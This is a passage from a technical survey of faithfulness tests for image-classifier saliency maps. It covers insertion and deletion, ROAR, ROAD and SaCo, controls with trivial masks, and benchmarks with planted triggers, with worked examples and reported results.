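4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels revealed and measure the area under the curve (AUC).

The deletion test starts from the whole picture and removes pixels in the same order. A good map has a large insertion area, because the probability rises early, and a small deletion area, because it falls early.

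In the four-patch example, the patches carry evidence 4, 2, 1 and 0, and the probability is sigmoid(−3 + kept evidence). A map that ranks them correctly gives these curves:

| Patches revealed or removed | Probability, insertion | Probability, deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.047 | 0.982 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.119 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.047 |
| Area under the curve | 0.795 | 0.295 |

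The area is the sum of the values, with the first and last halved, divided by the number of steps. For insertion, that is (0.024 + 0.731 + 0.953 + 0.982 + 0.491) / 4 = 0.795. The reverse ranking, which is the worst possible, scores 0.295 on insertion and 0.795 on deletion. Even a perfect ranking doesn't reach 1 on insertion or 0 on deletion here, so scores are comparable only between maps for the same pictures and classifier.

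If both tests use the same fill, revealing the most important pixels first produces the same composites as removing the least important first, but in reverse order. The tests' names can therefore mislead. The "pixel deletion" test that Trędowicz and colleagues use for SEAMS removes the least important pixels first, so a higher score is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred copy of the image because a constant fill can create misleading outlines. For deletion, they use a constant colour because blur can leave evidence behind. The blurred start raised the insertion scores of every method they compared.

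*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion. It treats deletion as the better test because the early composites stay close to the real photograph, whereas its insertion test starts from a black canvas.

Redundancy also affects how keep masks score. In a picture of five seals, a mask over one seal's face should do well on insertion, because the face alone raises the probability, but badly on deletion, because four seals remain after the face is removed. The high deletion score doesn't make the mask wrong, since the goal of the search was only to find a region sufficient for the prediction.

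### When most pixels are tied

Both tests need a complete ranking of the pixels, which a sparse mask doesn't provide. On a 224 by 224 image, a strictly binary mask that keeps 5% of the pixels has about 2,509 ones and 47,667 zeros. The mask ranks the ones ahead of the zeros, but the order within each group depends on how the program breaks ties.

*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) states that it takes tied pixels row by row from the top. For a mask that highlights 5% of the pixels and leaves the rest tied, the last 95% of the deletion curve therefore comes from deleting the remaining pixels from top to bottom. If the model still predicts the label after the first 5% are deleted, the mask's score depends partly on whether the rest of the object is high or low in the frame.

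In the four-patch example, a binary mask that keeps patches 1 and 2 is consistent with four rankings:

| Ranking | Insertion area |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.795 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0.788 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4 | 0.680 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 0.672 |

The same mask can score anywhere from 0.672 to 0.795, depending on how ties are broken. Averaging over several random tie-breaks would remove the luck, but the average, 0.734, is still below the score of a map that ranks all four patches correctly, because a binary mask isn't meant to provide a full ranking.

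Soft masks usually have fewer exact ties. SEAMS gives every pixel a positive value, so only pixels clipped at 1 can tie by design. But the order among thousands of values near 0 may depend mostly on where the search stopped.

Another option is to remove all tied pixels at once. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, remove every patch whose score is at or above a threshold, and raise or lower the threshold five percentiles at a time. This avoids ordering tied pixels arbitrarily, but with a binary mask the picture would jump from 5% removed to 100% removed.

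Because the tests use only the order of the pixels, they can also miss differences in mask size. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) compares two masks for the same artificial picture of digits, one focused and one that also covers features the classifier clearly doesn't use. Their insertion scores were 0.981 and 0.986, and both had a deletion score of 0.118. The paper's own metric, which subtracts a penalty for mask size, gave the focused mask 0.617 and the large one −0.019. The penalty brings back the problem of choosing a weight, now in the test instead of the search.

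### The saliency metric

The saliency metric of Dabkowski and Gal, which runs the classifier on the tightest rectangular crop around the marked region, does include size. Its formula is

s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

where a is the crop's share of the picture and p is the label's probability on the crop. Lower is better. The floor of 0.05 keeps the score from becoming unstable for tiny crops. Some examples, using natural logarithms:

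| Crop | a | p | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 1 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Tight crop | 0.10 | 0.90 | −2.197 |
| Tighter crop, below the floor | 0.02 | 0.90 | −2.890 |
| Crop that loses most of the evidence | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.000 |

For the whole image, log(a) is 0, so the score equals the keep loss, −log(p). With GoogLeNet on ImageNet, the whole-image score averaged 1.366. Crops from Dabkowski and Gal's masking network averaged 0.318, close to the 0.284 average for boxes drawn by people.

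A faint adversarial pattern in the mask can't affect the result, because the crop contains only unaltered pixels. This makes the metric a useful check on methods that search with composites. However, it tests the rectangle around the mask rather than the mask itself. Two small marked regions, or even two stray pixels, in opposite corners produce a crop of the whole picture, and a thin diagonal blood vessel also gets a large crop. Enlarging the crop doesn't preserve its proportions, so a long, narrow crop is stretched before it reaches the classifier.

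In this formula, halving the crop's area improves the score exactly as much as doubling the probability, until the area reaches the floor. So the last crop in the table scores better than the whole image, even though the classifier gives the label a probability of only 5% on the crop and 90% on the whole image. Anyone using the metric should also report the average area and probability separately.

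### Retraining after removal: ROAR

When the probability falls in a deletion test, there are two possible reasons. The removed pixels may have held evidence, or the classifier may be failing because it has never met a picture with holes. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, designed ROAR (remove and retrain) to rule out the second reason. For each saliency method, they:

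1. compute a map for every training and test picture;
2. replace the top-ranked share of pixels in each picture, such as 30%, with the average colour;
3. train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures;
4. measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.

They repeat this for shares of pixels from 10% to 90%, with five networks at each setting. If a map is good, removing the pixels it marks as important makes accuracy fall faster than removing random pixels does.

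A ResNet-50 trained on unaltered pictures labelled 76.68% of ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced. Networks retrained on pictures altered this way reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from unfamiliar input rather than missing information.

Plain gradients, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one) did no better under ROAR than random rankings. Two methods that combine many noisy maps, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better.

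Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the maps explain the original network, not the retrained one. This can hide how replacing inputs affects the original network, as it does in an artificial example from Hooker and colleagues. They used a linear model with 16 inputs, four of which carried information about the label. They ranked the 12 uninformative inputs as the most important, which was meant to be the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly as these inputs were replaced without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 had been replaced. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR.

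But the 12 inputs share noise with the four informative ones, and a least-squares model gives them weight to cancel that noise, so the original model did depend on them. ROAR correctly showed that the 12 inputs hold no information about the label on their own, but that describes the data rather than the model's dependence on them.

Redundancy is another difficulty for keep masks. If a mask marks one of five seals, the retrained network can learn from the other four, and accuracy may not fall at all. The reverse test, keep and retrain (KAR), suits keep masks better because it trains the new network only on the pixels the map ranks highest. Sarpong and Commey regard ROAR and KAR as among the more defensible tests because they control for unfamiliar input, though the computation needed for retraining has confined them to small-scale use.

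### Hiding the shape of the hole: ROAD

Retraining can also mislead, because the new network can learn to read the label from the shape of the removed region. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a task where the network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side, and the retrained network can get every answer right from the position of the hole. Accuracy doesn't fall, so ROAR gives the good map a bad score.

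They measured the leak on CIFAR-10 by training a ResNet-18 on the binary masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy on one method's masks, compared with about 85% on full pictures. This supports the earlier doubt about retraining on Carter and colleagues' scattered dots, whose positions might have revealed the label.

In the terms of information theory, if C is the class, M the mask and x′ the altered picture, then

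I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information the altered picture contains about the class, which limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape, and the third offsets it to the extent that the altered picture hides the mask. With a constant fill, a network can locate the filled region almost perfectly, so the third term is close to 0 and barely offsets the second.

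Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the removed pixels hard to detect. It fills them using noisy linear imputation, which sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weight 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If some neighbours are missing too, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't detect the filled pixels by checking for exact averages.

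To test the remedy, they ranked eight saliency methods under different versions of the test and computed how well the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

| Rankings compared | Constant fill | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most important removed first or least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With or without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
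| With or without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With a constant fill, the ranking of methods depended on the order in which pixels were removed. One variant of Integrated Gradients ranked last of four when the most important pixels were removed first, but first when the least important were. With the new fill, it ranked first in both orders. Retraining now made little difference, so ROAD omits it, which cut the time to test one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds. *H-Sets* (2026) uses ROAD, citing the artefacts of insertion and deletion and the computation ROAR requires.

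The eight methods were all variants of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, so the agreement may be weaker for optimised masks. The fill also restores much of the picture when the missing pixels are scattered, because their neighbours are mostly real, but it produces a smooth smear when they form one large region.

A removal test may therefore reward smooth maps, because removing a solid region destroys more information than removing scattered pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD. When the test keeps only the top-ranked pixels, the same fill should favour maps that scatter them.

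### Comparing groups one at a time: SaCo

All tests that remove pixels cumulatively have another weakness. By the time they reach the lowest-ranked 10% of pixels, they have removed all the others, so they never measure how that last 10% affects an intact picture. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) shows a case in which removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the probability by more than 0.9. After that, the curves for all three maps compared, one of them random, were almost flat.

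Their alternative, SaCo (Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient), removes one group of pixels at a time:

1. Sort the pixels by score and split them into K groups of equal size, usually ten.
2. Add up the scores in each group to get its salience.
3. Replace one group with the picture's average colour, record the drop in probability, and restore the group before replacing the next.
4. Compare every pair of groups. If the group with more salience causes at least as large a drop, add the difference in salience to the total. Otherwise subtract it.
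5. Divide the total by the sum of all the differences, ignoring their signs.

The SaCo score lies between −1 and 1. Larger differences in salience count for more, so the score depends on the values in the map and not just their order.

In the four-patch example, removing each patch alone lowers the probability by 0.482, 0.101, 0.029 and 0. A binary mask that keeps patches 1 and 2 has four pairs in which the two patches differ in salience. All four are in the right order, so the mask scores 1. A mask that keeps patches 1 and 3 gets one of its four pairs wrong, because removing patch 2 has more effect than removing patch 3, so it scores (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Tied pairs have a salience difference of 0 and add nothing to the score, so SaCo doesn't penalise a mask for leaving patches 1 and 2 unranked.

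SaCo doesn't remove the problem of ties for very small masks. With ten groups and a mask that keeps 2% of a picture, the first group contains the kept pixels and another 8% of the picture that an arbitrary rule selects. SaCo also has trouble with redundancy. Removing one of five seals may hardly change the label's probability, so a mask over that seal can score poorly even if that seal alone is enough for the label.

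The number of groups affects the results considerably. The average score of the Transformer Attribution method across three transformers on ImageNet fell from 0.568 with five groups to 0.291 with twenty. Another method, ATTCAT, rose from sixth of ten to second, mainly because its score held steady while others fell.

SaCo can also test models that don't output class probabilities. In *Explaining RhythmFormer*, Chen and Nordling (2026) applied it to a network that estimates a person's pulse from a video of their face. They replaced the drop in probability with the average difference between the pulse waveforms predicted before and after removing a group.

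### SEAMS under ROAD

Trędowicz and colleagues' evaluation of SEAMS shows how much the choice of test matters for sparse masks. They kept the top-ranked pixels of each picture, filled the rest with noisy linear imputation and recorded the label's probability. They also ran ROAD over the full range, in both removal orders. The results for the transformer ViT-B/16, in percent, include these:

| Method | Top 10% kept | Top 20% kept | Area, least important removed first (higher is better) | Area, most important removed first (lower is better) |
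|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 39.7 |
| DAVE | 56.4 | 70.7 | 76.7 | 64.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.0 | 75.3 | 83.1 | 51.2 |
| iGOS++ | 42.8 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 27.4 |
| LeGrad | 26.0 | 53.4 | 71.3 | 23.2 |
| Extremal Perturbations | 23.7 | 47.7 | 70.4 | 44.4 |

DAVE and LeGrad are gradient-based methods for transformers, and iGOS++ optimises masks with the help of integrated gradients.

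SEAMS has a large lead when only 10% of the pixels remain, which is the test closest to its objective. At 20%, it leads the next method by about 5 points. Over the full range, Integrated Gradients does slightly better than SEAMS when the least important pixels are removed first. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that Integrated Gradients can give negative scores, unlike SEAMS, so the first pixels removed are those that count against the label, and the label's probability keeps rising. When the most important pixels are removed first, SEAMS comes fourth of the ten methods they tested. This isn't surprising, because SEAMS selects one sufficient region and leaves out the spare evidence elsewhere.

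The fill may also explain part of the spread. LeGrad is among the best when its top pixels are removed and among the worst when only they are kept, which is consistent with ROAD favoring smooth maps in the first test and penalizing them in the second. Extremal Perturbations keeps compact, smooth regions, so the fill has little information for estimating pixels elsewhere. Its 23.7% may therefore understate how well its masks preserve the label on a blurred background, the fill the method was designed for.

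The cost study gives a less expected result. Trędowicz and colleagues ran shorter searches on 100 pictures and tested the masks in the same way:

| Search steps | Seconds per picture | Top 10% kept (%) | Top 20% kept (%) | Area with average-colour fill, least important removed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9 | 79.6 | 83.4 | 64.9 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 79.7 | 83.9 | 66.5 |
| 200 | 20.0 | 79.6 | 82.7 | 68.5 |
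| 500 | 49.4 | 73.1 | 80.1 | 68.3 |

The full search takes ten times as long as the shortest one and scores 6.5 points lower at the 10% budget. Trędowicz and colleagues attribute the lower score to sparsity, because a longer search produces a sparser mask, which ranks fewer pixels. If a mask gives high values to only 3% of the pixels, a test that keeps 10% has to take the other 7% from pixels to which the search gave low values.

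The four-patch example shows the same effect. Suppose one mask keeps only patch 1, another keeps patches 1 and 2, and the test keeps two patches. The larger mask scores 0.953. For the smaller mask, the second patch is chosen at random from patches 2, 3 and 4, which gives an average score of 0.855. The smaller mask therefore scores lower on average, even if the user wanted only patch 1.

A test at a fixed budget can therefore penalise sparse masks, and anyone who tuned SEAMS on the 10% score would stop the search early and get larger masks. It would be fairest to also test each mask at its own size and report its area next to the probability.

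But sparsity may not be the whole explanation. A longer search also has more time to fit the mask to the blurred background it uses, which would lower the mask's score with any other fill. The average-colour scores level off between 200 and 500 steps, so they don't rule this out. Testing the masks at their own sizes with several fills would separate the two effects.

### Circular evaluation

Mask methods search for composites that preserve or destroy a label, and these tests also use composites to score the methods. Gupta and colleagues note that recent methods greatly outperform older ones partly because they try to optimise such evaluations directly. *Learn to Rank* (2026) goes furthest, training a network on smooth approximations of the deletion and insertion tests and then reporting its scores on those tests.

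Searching for the map with the largest insertion area is reasonable if that area is what faithfulness means, because that map is then the most faithful one. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) has this condition in its title, and optimises both the insertion and deletion areas directly.

The defence fails if a search can raise the score in ways unrelated to how the classifier handles the original picture. The masks for wrong labels that lower a method's soundness show that this happens. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises the insertion curve and then examines the network's hidden computation, to detect cases in which the network gives the right output for the composite but computes it differently than for the original picture. It concludes that a high insertion area shows that the kept pixels are sufficient along that particular series of composites.

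The simplest way to make an evaluation less circular is to test with a fill that the search didn't use. Gupta and colleagues search with random photographs and test with grey. The SEAMS search doesn't use ROAD's fill, but that fill is a smooth interpolation, so it is closer to SEAMS's blur than grey would be.

Using more than one fill is better, because a method's lead may depend on the fill. *MambaLIFT* (2026), a method for a family of vision networks called VMamba, beat its closest rival on two such networks when average colour replaced the pixels. With a blurred fill, it no longer beat that rival on both. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* scores every method with two kinds of replacement. Reporting results at several budgets is also better, because a lead may depend on the budget too, as the SEAMS scores at 10%, at 20% and over the full range show.

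Testing the masks on a different network removes the circularity most directly. SEAMS masks made for ViT-S/16 kept most of their score on ConvNeXt-Tiny, and vice versa. Averaged over both directions, they beat Integrated Gradients, which does not optimise composites, by about 26 points on the network they were made for and about 23 points on the other. Fitting to the scoring network therefore explains little of their lead.

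This check no longer measures what the original network used. The masks for the two networks overlapped by only about 0.13 on average, compared with about 0.6 for repeated searches on one network. A mask can evidently be sufficient for a network even when a search on that network would have picked other pixels.

### Whether the tests agree

These tests often rank saliency methods in different orders, which suggests that they don't all measure the same property. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) compares rankings from ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion and finds that they usually differ. Wu and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients ranked best on three metrics that remove the most important pixels first, but worst on one that removes the least important pixels first.

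Wu and colleagues also found that four established metrics had an average rank correlation of 0.48 with one another, while SaCo's correlation with each of them was between 0.18 and 0.22. They conclude that SaCo measures something the others don't. That is plausible given how SaCo works, but a low correlation could also come from noise, and SaCo's sensitivity to the number of groups is a reason for caution.

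*DocXEval* (2026) ran a larger comparison on models that read documents instead of classifying photographs. Five of its faithfulness metrics, including one similar to the deletion test, correlated strongly with each other. A sixth correlated moderately with those five, at about 0.5 to 0.65, and two showed no correlation with the others.

Metrics that remove features in similar ways share the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Disagreement can also be an artefact of the fill. When Rong and colleagues changed only the fill, the correlation between the two removal orders rose from about 0 to about 0.6. Two papers that report "faithfulness" may therefore rank the same methods differently without either being wrong. Their scores mean little unless the papers also state the fill, removal order, budget and rule for ties.

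## Checks against known answers and trivial masks

A faithfulness score needs to be compared with the score that an uninformative explanation gets on the same test. A mask that keeps the whole picture, a box in the middle of every picture and a map of random numbers contain no information about the classifier. If one of them scores as well as a real method, the test gives no evidence that the method found anything.

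### What trivial masks score

Phang and colleagues ran three such controls alongside their masking networks on ImageNet. Besides localisation error and the saliency metric, they used two other comparisons with human annotations, F1 and pixel average precision. F1 combines precision, the share of the mask that lies inside a human-drawn box, with recall, the share of the box that the mask covers. Pixel average precision compares the map's ranking of pixels with hand-drawn outlines of objects, on a different collection of photographs.

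| Mask | Localisation error (%) | F1 (%) | Saliency metric (lower is better) | Pixel average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 50.9 | 59.8 | 0.44 | 27.2 |
| Keep nothing | 100.0 | 0.0 | 4.72 | 27.2 |
| Central box, half the picture | 68.1 | 56.1 | −0.09 | 36.7 |
| Trained with the keep objective alone, fixed classifier | 39.8 | 21.7 | 0.14 | 55.8 |
| Best trained result in each column | 33.2 | 64.7 | −0.03 | 64.2 |

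A mask that keeps the whole picture scores within five F1 points of the best trained masker, mostly because ImageNet objects tend to be large. If the human-drawn box covers 43% of a picture, the whole-picture mask has a recall of 100% and a precision of 43%, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.43 / 1.43, or 60%. Localisation error separates the whole-picture mask from the trained masker better, because the whole-picture mask succeeds only when the object's box fills more than half of the picture, which happens in about half of the pictures.

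The masker trained with the keep objective alone has an F1 of 21.7. Its masks kept only 11.2% of the picture on average, so their recall was low. Keeping everything scores far higher, so choosing between the two by F1 would favor a mask that explains nothing.

The saliency metric has the opposite weakness, because it rewards small crops. Cropping the whole picture to the central box halves the area, which improves the score by 0.69, but also loses some evidence, which worsens the score by about 0.16. The box therefore scores −0.09, better than the trained maskers in the same experiments.

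Gupta and colleagues tested a smoother version of the central box, a Gaussian that is brightest in the middle of the picture and fades towards the edges. On Imagenette it scored 0.74 on insertion, the same as their own method, and −0.97 on the saliency metric, slightly better than their method's −0.90. They suspected it did well because photographers centre their subjects. To test this, they made an off-centre set, Imagenette-Corner. The usual procedure resizes a picture to 256 by 256 pixels and cuts out the middle, but they cut out a random 180 by 180 corner and enlarged it.

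| Map | Insertion, usual → corner | Completeness, usual → corner | Soundness, usual → corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 0.74 → 0.64 | 0.84 → 0.76 | 0.84 → 0.84 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.75 → 0.69 | 0.71 → 0.68 | 0.84 → 0.82 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.59 → 0.53 | 0.57 → 0.53 | 0.60 → 0.48 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 0.66 → 0.33 | 0.58 → 0.52 | 0.82 → 0.78 |
| Centred Gaussian | 0.74 → 0.62 | 0.64 → 0.50 | 0.71 → 0.54 |
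| Random numbers | 0.45 → 0.35 | 0.38 → 0.36 | 0.69 → 0.64 |

The Gaussian's insertion score fell by 0.12, but the scores for the random map and Gupta and colleagues' map also fell, each by 0.10. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the corner pictures being harder to recognise. The completeness and soundness scores support the centring explanation better, since the Gaussian lost more than any other map on both.

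Even on the off-centre crops, the Gaussian beat two of the four mask methods on insertion. These corner crops are a mild test, because they only shift the middle of the original picture from 50% to about 70% of the way across, so a broad spot in the centre still reveals part of the subject.

Some tests can't separate any method from chance. In tests by Gupta and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a map of random numbers scored 0.22 on the saliency metric, and four real maps scored 0.22 or 0.23. On CIFAR-100, the random map scored 0.77 and the real maps scored 0.77 to 0.79. One likely reason is that the best crop of such small pictures is often the whole picture, so every map gets the same crop.

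The trivial map that does best also depends on the test. Trędowicz and colleagues included a centre box and randomly scattered pixels when they tested SEAMS with ROAD's fill, which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours. With 10% of the pixels kept, the average class probabilities, in percent, were:

| Map | ViT-S/16 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS, mask made for the same network | 58.8 | 67.7 |
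| Scattered random pixels | 51.6 | 43.9 |
| Integrated Gradients, map made for the same network | 28.3 | 47.1 |
| Centre box | 13.5 | 17.4 |

The centre box did well on the saliency metric but comes last here. Scattered pixels, which suit this fill, come second on ViT-S/16, well ahead of Integrated Gradients. On that model, SEAMS beats the centre box by 45 points but scattered pixels by only 7, so a comparison with the centre box alone would overstate how far SEAMS outperforms an empty explanation. Interpreting a score under this fill requires at least one compact and one scattered control.

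### Agreement with human boxes

Human-drawn boxes provide a known answer about where the object is, but a classifier may also rely on the object's surroundings, such as the road under a car. Using the boxes themselves as masks would give a localisation error of zero for any classifier, including one with random weights.

Another problem is that sufficient masks leave out spare evidence, as SEAMS did with the strawberries and the rows of monitors. Trędowicz and colleagues argue that this follows from the objective and isn't a failure of localisation. If the mask were scored against a box around the entire row of monitors, most of the row would count as missed.

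Box scores are still useful to someone who wants to find objects without paying people to outline them. But a masking network can learn to do this from very little data. Phang and colleagues trained one on ten pictures per class and got a localisation error of 38.5%, compared with 35.8% for the fully trained version. Ten pictures from each of 1,000 classes worked better than 125 from each of 100, so variety mattered more than quantity. They say researchers should rethink the metrics as well as the methods because of this result. The network uses the classifier's late layers, which already contain much of the information about where objects are, so a good box score may mostly reflect how easily a small network can extract that information.

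In medicine, a specialist's judgement often replaces the box. Trędowicz and colleagues treat this judgement as separate from faithfulness. A deletion test measures whether the marked pixels matter to the model, while an ophthalmologist judges whether they mean anything clinically. On their retinal photographs, SEAMS scored 65.9 and SmoothGrad 62.8 when they removed the least important pixels first, a difference that was not statistically significant. The plain gradient scored 58.6. The comparison included no trivial map, so it's hard to tell how high any reasonable ordering of the pixels would have scored.

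### Planting the cause

Researchers can know what causes a classifier's output if they plant the cause themselves. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, did this with trojans, hidden rules that make a network give a chosen label whenever a trigger appears. They pasted a 64 by 64 pixel patch onto one in every 3,000 ImageNet pictures, changed the labels of those pictures, and retrained a ResNet-50 on the result. A smiley face patch, for example, made the network output "bullfrog". They blurred the edges of the patches so that the network couldn't just learn to detect a sharp square. After retraining, the patches produced the chosen label on at least 85% of the pictures they targeted.

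They ran 16 attribution methods on 100 pictures with patches and measured the average absolute difference between each map and the true mask, which is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods beat an edge detector most of the time, but most almost never beat a blank map of zeros. Occlusion, the old method of sliding a patch across the picture, was the exception.

A blank map is hard to beat here because the trigger is small. It covers 4,096 of 50,176 pixels, or 8.2%, so the blank map is wrong on only 8.2% of the picture:

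| Map | Average distance from the true mask |
|---|---|
| Blank | 0.082 |
| Trigger at 1, everything else at 0.1 | 0.092 |
| Trigger at 1, everything else at 0.05 | 0.046 |
| Binary mask on 2% of the picture, all inside the trigger | 0.062 |
| Binary mask on 2% of the picture, half inside the trigger | 0.082 |

The map in the second row identifies the trigger perfectly but still scores worse than the blank map, because its low values across the other 92% of the picture add up. To beat the blank map, a map's average value has to be more than 11 times as high on the trigger as elsewhere. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a map can fail this test and still help a person find the trigger. They add that the blank map isn't a strong baseline, since a map that marks only a single pixel on the trigger would beat it.

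A binary mask passes if more than half of its pixels lie on the trigger. This suits keep masks, because a mask that covers only the smiley's eyes can pass if the eyes are enough to produce "bullfrog". But none of the 16 methods tested optimised a mask, so the experiment doesn't show whether optimised masks would pass.

In a later version of the paper, titled *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues instead measured the correlation between each map and the true mask. This measure doesn't penalize a map for a uniform haze. It also rules out the blank map as a baseline, because correlation is undefined for a constant map. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector on this measure, though five other methods, including LIME, beat it modestly on average.

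The planted answer isn't always complete. Two of the four patches worked only on pictures of one class. For example, a green star made the network label a wallet "orangutan" but was meant to have no effect on other objects. That label depends on both the star and the wallet, so a faithful mask that included part of the wallet would lose points for it.

BAM, a benchmark by Yang and Kim (2019), compares saliency maps from two classifiers instead of relying on a single true mask. It pastes objects from COCO photographs into pictures of scenes, and uses these pictures to train one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. A good map should give the pasted object more importance for the object classifier than for the scene classifier. If the object's sharp outline attracts any extra attention, it should do so in both maps, so comparing them largely cancels out the effect. Gupta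 and colleagues note that their own composites with random photographs resemble BAM's pictures.

### Planted features in recent tests

A saliency map can highlight a planted feature that the classifier never learned to use, so it is important to check the same feature in several classifiers. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats, so it carried no information about the label. The third had no watermarks.

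The first group of networks clearly used the watermark. Their score for separating cats from dogs (the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 on pictures with the same imbalance to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Yet all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to the watermark's area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of an edge filter that doesn't use the network.

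A person who saw the watermark highlighted in the first group would have been right that the network relied on it, but the map would have looked much the same if the network hadn't relied on it. Clark and colleagues therefore call for re-examining earlier studies that counted a highlighted watermark as a success.

Despite this result, some such maps may have been accurate about their networks. A network may use an uninformative watermark to subtract it from the fur underneath. Even the networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half of the test pictures had one, at 0.87 instead of 0.90, so the watermark affected their outputs. A map can correctly show this effect and still be useless for finding features that the network wrongly uses as evidence for a label.

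Optimised masks might do better, though these experiments didn't include any. Under a keep objective with a size penalty, the search should drop a watermark that doesn't raise the probability of "dog", because keeping it only increases the penalty, but it may keep one that the network uses as evidence for "dog". The same three groups of networks would be a good way to test this prediction.

Varying the strength of the shortcut gives a finer check. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* added a patch to a growing share of the dog pictures in CIFAR-10, then put the same patch on ships. As the share grew, the network mislabelled more of the patched ships, and more of the map's top 10% of pixels fell inside the patch. A map that responded only to the patch's sharp edges should have highlighted it about equally whatever the share of patched dogs.

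*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) is also more favourable to attribution. It describes maps that often give abnormally high importance to the area around a trigger, which helps distinguish trojaned networks from clean ones. It warns that the approach may not work for object detection and segmentation, where triggers usually don't stand out this way. Detecting a trojan is also easier than explaining one picture, because an unusual pattern can reveal a problem without marking the trigger accurately.

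### Scrambling the network

Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test, described earlier, needs no planted feature. Researchers usually randomise the weights layer by layer from the output backwards and check whether the map changes. A related test retrains the network on shuffled labels.

Optimised masks generally pass tests that randomise the classifier's layers or its training labels. Phang and colleagues found that their masks became less similar to the originals as they randomised more layers. When they shuffled the labels, the rank correlation between the original and new masks was close to zero for a fixed classifier and about 0.13 for continually trained ones. A similarity measure based on the directions of edges gave 0.49 and 0.52 respectively. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing the typical score for two unrelated masks. Gupta and colleagues randomised only the last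 layer of a ResNet-18 and judged by eye that the masks became less coherent.

These methods can easily pass a test of whether scrambling the classifier changes the map, so passing is only weak evidence that their maps are faithful. A masking network takes the classifier's internal activations as input, and a per-image search runs the classifier at every step, so scrambling the classifier disrupts both. A map of random numbers, drawn afresh each time, would also pass perfectly.

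When Trędowicz and colleagues tested SEAMS by randomising every weight, the selected regions barely overlapped with the originals, but the correlation between the masks was still 0.278. Mask size may also explain some of the low overlap. If a random network gives nearly the same output for every picture, an almost empty mask is enough to preserve that output and will overlap very little with the original mask.

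### Repeating the search

A mask that changes every time someone runs the search is hard to trust. Trędowicz and colleagues ran SEAMS with five random seeds on each of two networks and compared the masks, then compared masks across the networks:

| Masks compared | Correlation, class probability | Correlation, overall summary | Correlation, patch-level features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16, different seeds | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
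| ConvNeXt-Tiny, different seeds | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

They conclude that the differences between networks reflect the evidence each one selects, not noise in the search. The gap between the rows supports this. However, the correlations between trained networks are about as low as the 0.278 between a trained network and a random one, so correlation alone can't show that two trained networks have more in common.

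Overlap is a clearer measure, and for class probabilities the two networks' masks overlapped by about 0.13, three times the 0.042 in the randomisation test. At the average mask sizes for this target, 1.7% and 1.2% of the picture, two randomly placed masks would overlap by about 0.007. If both fell at random inside an object that filled a fifth of the picture, they would overlap by about 0.04. The two networks therefore share more evidence than chance or a common object would explain, though most of the pixels they select still differ.

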